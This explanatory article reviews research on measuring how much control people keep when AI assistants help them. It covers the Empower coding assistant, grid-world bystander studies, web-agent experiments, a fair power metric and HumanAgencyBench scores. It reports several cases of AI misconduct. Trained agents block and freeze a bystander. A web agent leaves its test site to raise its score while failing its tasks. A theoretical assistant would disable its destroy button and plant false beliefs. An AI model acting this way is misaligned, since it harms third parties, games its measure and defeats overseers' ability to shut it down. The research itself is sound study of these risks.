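| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8 | 8.6 | 10.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0 | 8.8 | 10.1 |

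Ellis and colleagues report an average rise of 192% over the baseline, but that figure matches only the first row of their results. The rises in the other rows range from 31% to 151%, and the average of all six is about 107%. The average rise over the best alternative in each row is about 69%. Empower still came first in every row, which is fairly strong evidence that it helps in this setting.

The setting favours caution, though, because the simulated programmer could not change code once it was in the program and so could not undo a bad suggestion after accepting it. The comparison also did not include a programmer working alone, so some of the gain may come from Empower hindering the programmer less than the alternatives did.

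Short suggestions alone did not help the Llama programmer as much as Empower did. When the researchers capped an untrained assistant's suggestions at 10 tokens, the programmer accepted more than half of them, a higher share than with Empower, but solved fewer problems.

In a further study, 18 people each spent 25 minutes alone on a Python problem, then 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants, in random order. One was Empower, with a much looser threshold of about 6% that people in a pilot study had preferred. The other was the same model without Empower's training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

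| | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Fourteen of the 18 said they would enjoy using Empower more. If people had no preference, a result at least that favourable to Empower would happen about 1.5% of the time. Only 11 found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be due to chance.

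The assistant gives the programmer more choice partly by suggesting less. By these figures, it showed each person about a third as much text as the untrained assistant, and people accepted about 17 of its suggestions, compared with 21 of the untrained one's. The study had no untrained assistant that made equally few and equally short suggestions, so we can't tell how much people valued where the suggestions stopped and how much they valued having fewer and shorter ones. The study also measured what people liked and deleted, but not whether they solved more problems.

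### Taking control from a bystander

The assistant has to put the furniture from the corridor somewhere. If it stacks the furniture in front of one of a neighbour's two doors, the neighbour's empowerment drops from 1 bit to 0. An assistant that measures only its user's empowerment doesn't count this loss.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested how often an assistant disempowers a bystander while helping a user. They generated five-by-five grid worlds with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each walked to a goal square, and a new goal then appeared elsewhere. The assistant learned either to raise the user's empowerment or to help the user reach an inferred goal. The bystander counted as disempowered if they had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

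| What the assistant can do | Bystander loses when it raises the user's empowerment | Bystander loses when it pursues the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout from the first row, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and could not pull them back. It then stood on the goal square for the rest of the episode while the bystander repeatedly tried to reach it. Its training did not reward blocking anyone. The assistant that pursued the user's goal did not block the bystander, probably because its movements had to help reach a particular destination.

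The choice between the two objectives made no clear difference when the assistant could only move adjacent boxes, but it made a large difference when the assistant could do more. In the last row, the goal-based assistant froze the bystander whenever the bystander moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The other assistant had less reason to freeze anyone, because its estimate of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random. More capable assistants did not always do more harm. An assistant that can move any box has more ways to help its user, and some of them do not harm the bystander.

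These rates don't carry over to offices or hospitals. The program that generated the layouts was designed to start the user in spots where boxes could trap them, and any loss counts under the paper's definition, however small. The paper also measures loss by comparison with a random assistant. In another layout, the bystander starts boxed into a corner and the trained assistant leaves the box where it is. A random assistant would sometimes move the box by accident, so the trained one counts as disempowering the bystander although it has done nothing to them.

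One remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 further layouts. In 106 of them, the ordinary empowerment assistant had disempowered the bystander. The joint version raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Nobody has yet measured how often bystanders lose empowerment this way in daily life. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants, leaves harm to other people through AI-mediated actions for future work.

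### Options that nobody wants or can use

Empowerment counts possible outcomes regardless of their value. A corridor that leads to four broom cupboards scores 2 bits, while one that leads to a single well-equipped office scores 0. Song and colleagues make the same point about salary negotiations, where one strong job offer can be worth more than several poor ones.

In their experiments with AI agents, agents with more empowerment also earned more reward on three of four kinds of website, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. There was no such relationship on shopping sites, probably because the hard part was reasoning about prices rather than getting to the right page. On the Reddit tasks, one model left the test site in 40% of its runs and browsed the real internet, which raised its empowerment score while it failed its tasks. In a customer-service test, the weakest models made up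 invalid tool calls. Each call produced a different error message, and the measure counted this variety as control. An assistant trained to raise a person's score could exploit the same weakness by giving them many different but useless outcomes.

The measure does detect some real changes in control. When an agent had to find a password and log in to a shop's administration page, typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, while typing invalid ones scored about zero or slightly less.

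To have control, people also need to know about their options. The original definition of empowerment takes the maximum over everything a person could do, so an unlocked door counts even if they believe it is locked. Ellis and colleagues use a variant called effective empowerment, which depends on how people actually behave. With this variant, a door the person believes is locked adds nothing, but someone who could go anywhere and always chooses the kitchen also scores 0.

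*Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* found that dealing with an agent whose behaviour is hard to predict lowers an agent's empowerment. In simulations, agents that maximised their empowerment therefore kept out of each other's way. This helps avoid collisions, but an assistant that applied the same rule to its user might steer them away from lively, unpredictable people.

Finally, people sometimes have good reason to close an option. Someone who blocks gambling sites on their phone has fewer possible outcomes tonight, and an assistant that maximised tonight's empowerment would lift the block. Measuring empowerment over a longer period helps here, since a person who loses their savings has fewer choices next year. It doesn't help when someone promises to care for a relative and gives up other plans because the promise matters more to them.

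### Counting everyone's power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that deals with some of these problems. It brings goals back in, but covers a wide range of goals a person might have instead of guessing the one they do have. For each possible goal, the assistant estimates C, the chance that the person would reach it if they tried, reduced for delay. With the setting Heitzig and Potham favour, the person's power is

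I = log₂(C₁² + C₂² + …).

Squaring the probabilities favours reliable outcomes. A choice between two certain results gives log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses has four possible results, each with probability 1/2 once its coin is chosen, and gives log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits.

The chances also account for human error, so a longer menu is not always better. Suppose a person is 20 times as likely to pick the item they want as any other particular item. With four items, they get the right one 87% of the time and have 1.6 bits of power. Their power peaks at 2.4 bits with 19 items and falls to 1.5 with 100. This gives the assistant a reason to avoid offering too many choices. But with 19 items the person picks the wrong one nearly half the time, and many people would surely prefer a shorter list.

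To combine several people's power, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …),

where a higher ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each give a P of 1. If one has 4 bits and the other 0, the sum is the same but P falls to about −0.09, and it stays below zero however much the first person gains. An assistant that used this formula would have little reason to block the neighbour's door. With ξ = 3, taking away one person's last bit is never worth it if only seven others gain, provided they also start with 1 bit each.

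An earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), treats the ability to pursue diverse goals as essential to wellbeing, and therefore as something an assistant can promote without measuring wellbeing directly. This is plausible, but power and wellbeing don't always go together, as when someone keeps a promise that requires sacrifice.

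The 2026 paper works out what such an assistant would do in simple cases. The assistant would ask for confirmation before an irreversible step. If people give a mistaken command 10% of the time and delay matters little, it would ask once. It would also commit in advance to particular responses, because people can plan better when they know how it will react.

Other results are more worrying. If people can do more with the assistant's help, destroying it permanently reduces their power, so the assistant would usually disable a button that destroys it. It would leave a pause button working unless pausing became too frequent or too disruptive. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them coordinate. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether such behaviour is undesirable, since it occurs only when it raises human power as they measure it. A person who wants to switch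 the assistant off for good would probably object to the disabled button. These results are theoretical, and Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to break the approach.

### How assistants from 2025 scored

Developers can also look for specific behaviours that leave people in control. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models for six such behaviours, with 500 questions for each behaviour. One language model wrote the questions, and another, OpenAI's o3, marked the answers by deducting points for listed faults.

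| Behaviour | Average score |
|---|---|
| Following a user's unusual values instead of steering them elsewhere | 42% |
| Correcting a false statement in the user's message | 40% |
| Leaving important life decisions to the user | 39% |
| Helping a student work out an answer | 34% |
| Declining to act as a partner or a personal adviser | 33% |
| Asking for missing information | 24% |

In one test, a statistics student asked for help understanding a result without being given the explanation directly. One model explained it anyway and scored 0 out of 10. Another suggested a small experiment and asked guiding questions, and it scored 10.

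No developer did well on everything. Anthropic's models had the highest scores overall and were the most likely to leave big decisions to the user (60%, compared with 18% for xAI's), but they were the worst at respecting unusual values (25%). Newer models were not consistently better. The latest ones asked for missing information far more often, with some scoring above 80%. But on turning down close relationships with users, Anthropic's models fell from about 90% in the Claude 3.5 generation to between 12% and 24% in Claude 4. The newest models tested were GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude 4.1 Opus, so the scores are weak evidence about the assistants people use now.

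The marking was reasonably consistent. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people rate 900 of the answers, and o3's scores matched the average human rating more closely than individual people's did. A high score may not mean more control for the user, because each test covers a single reply and some criteria are debatable. Empower, for example, never asks a question, yet most people in its study preferred it. In the tests about life decisions, the user explicitly asks the model to decide, and a model that refuses takes away the option of delegating. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that some users will prefer lower-scoring assistants, and advise developers against training models to maximise the scores.
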